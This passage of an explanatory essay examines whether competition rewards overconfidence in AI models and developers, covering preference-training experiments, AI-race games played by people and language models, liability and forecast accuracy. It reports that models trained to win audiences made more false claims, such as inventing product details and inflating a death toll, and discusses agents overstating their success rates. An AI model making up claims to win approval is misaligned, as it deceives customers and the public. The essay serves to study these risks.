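| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. In another, it raised a bombing's reported death toll from 78 to 80.

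People also preferred the trained model's sales pitches, as the simulated customers had. El and Zou showed them pairs of pitches from Llama, and they chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%.

These results don't show that the audiences were rewarding lies. After training, the share of Llama's sales pitches with false claims rose by about 0.3 percentage points, but its win rate was about 6 points above chance. Even if every extra falsehood had turned a certain loss into a win, falsehoods would explain only a small part of that gain. The audience must mostly have liked something else about the pitches, unless GPT-4o missed many false claims. For Qwen's social media posts, falsehoods could explain up to about 3 points of the 7.5-point gain.

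A trait can therefore spread because it accompanies whatever wins. Overconfidence might spread this way if training rewards vivid, specific writing and the model makes up details to produce it. If so, a developer might reduce overconfidence by removing false pitches before training, and might lose very few sales.

El and Zou did not measure how sure the models were of their claims, so the results are about deception rather than overconfidence. They also trained each model only once, so the experiment cannot show whether the falsehoods would keep increasing over many generations.

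### Idealised races between developers

Developers compete with each other, as their models do, and a developer that overrates its ability to manage risks might release systems sooner. Two 2026 experiments examined a simple race of this kind, but both measured risk-taking rather than overconfidence.

The first is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which people recruited online played rival companies in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also immediately earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

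Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything she had earned:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which she played Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who finished behind kept her smaller earnings whatever she had done. These rules are enough to calculate a player's average earnings if both players stick to one choice throughout.

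| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59.0 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59.0 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At the two higher risks, a player does best by staying Safe if her rival does, but against a rival who always plays Unsafe, she does slightly better by playing Unsafe too, even at a maximum risk of 90%. Unsafe play in this game is therefore poor evidence of overconfidence, because a player can judge the risk perfectly and still take it, and the screen showed players how much risk they had accumulated.

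Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general taste for risk would be linked to their choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people tended to copy their rivals. When the players were level and a participant had just played Safe, her odds of switching to Unsafe were about 80% higher if her rival had just played Unsafe.

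The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players chose Safe, players who were further behind chose Unsafe more often, but this result was barely statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, so another experiment would need to confirm the result.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people had played Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Each model's behaviour mostly stayed within a narrow range, while people differed widely from one another.

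Models clearly differ in how much risk they take in this game. Risk-takers also tended to win the race, as the rules would suggest. Human winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, and among the models the difference was about 20 points. But the game had no later generation to inherit the winners' behaviour, and the differences between models may not be stable enough to pass on. In the models tested with a range of risk personas, describing the company's executive as very bold rather than very cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 points.

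It is also unclear whether the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but worked out the current state of the game only 37.0% of the time and the expected payoff 16.7% of the time. A model that can't calculate its prospects may choose Unsafe for reasons unrelated to risk. The other models did not take this test and may have understood the game better.

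### Who pays when a system fails

The contest model suggests one reason to expect overconfidence among developers. In its simplest version, overconfidence is an advantage when the prize is worth more than one and a half times the cost of a fight. Only the cost to the player making the decision counts. El and Zou point out that the public usually bears harms such as disinformation, while the organisation responsible may pay only if a court finds it liable.

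Suppose that winning a market is worth 5 to a developer, and a failed release does harm worth 10. If the developer bears a fifth of the harm, its cost is 2 and its benefit-to-cost ratio is 2.5, above the threshold of 1.5. If it bears all the harm, the ratio is 0.5, and overconfidence has no general advantage. The ratio falls below the threshold only if the developer bears more than a third of the harm.

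This is an inference from the model, and nobody has tested it on AI developers. A release differs from the contest in the model, where a player suffers a loss only when a rival fights back. A faulty system can fail without any rival, and its developer can lose customers, staff and investors as well as lawsuits. The race experiments do not settle the matter, because their setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk.

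A high ratio may also reflect developers' decisions more than their beliefs. A developer that expects others to bear the harm from its failures has a reason to release early even if it knows exactly how likely those failures are. Making the developer liable for the harm would then slow it down, but giving it accurate information would do little. Liability may work less well on a sincerely overconfident developer, because such a developer expects to avoid the failures it would have to pay for.

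### Work that customers can check

Competition can also reward accuracy. Customers can often test an AI agent's work, for example by running tests on a program or checking the source for a fact. In the Hunger Game debates, the threat of removal produced far less boasting on questions with a known answer than on open ones.

Agents can also build up a record much faster than people. An agent could complete 20 tasks in a day, while a human executive might need decades to make 20 comparable decisions. Suppose a coding agent says it has an 85% chance of completing each task but succeeds only 60% of the time. After 20 tasks, its customer would expect 17 successes and typically see about 12. If the agent's 85% estimate were accurate, it would have 12 or fewer successes less than 1% of the time.

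This protects customers only if they keep the record and the tests measure what they want. Code can pass its tests and still contain a security flaw that nobody finds for a year. Strategic advice, persuasive essays and claims that a new system is safe are even harder to check. Competition is likely to discourage overconfidence in some uses of AI and allow it in others. A model that sells well for coding may also behave the same way in work that nobody can easily check.

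### Confident forecasts that came close

Company leaders' bold predictions about AI, often cited as evidence that competition rewards overconfident developers, have been fairly accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

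Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. AI's progress in mathematics surprised people even more. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

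The especially rapid scenario in *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is one bold forecast that overestimated the pace of AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace described, a figure they later revised to about 75%. But even this scenario underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

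These results are a reason not to assume that a developer's confidence about AI progress is mistaken. They are weaker evidence about whether developers overrate themselves. Company leaders have an advantage over outside forecasters because they know about unreleased models, and their spending helps make their predictions come true. A period of unexpectedly fast progress also makes anyone who habitually predicts fast progress look like a good forecaster.

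AI company leaders who correctly predict the speed of progress can still be overconfident in other ways. Several could each wrongly expect their own company to stay ahead, which would be overplacement. Forecasts of revenue and test scores also do not show whether developers overrate their ability to keep their systems safe, which is the belief that matters most when a failure would harm other people.
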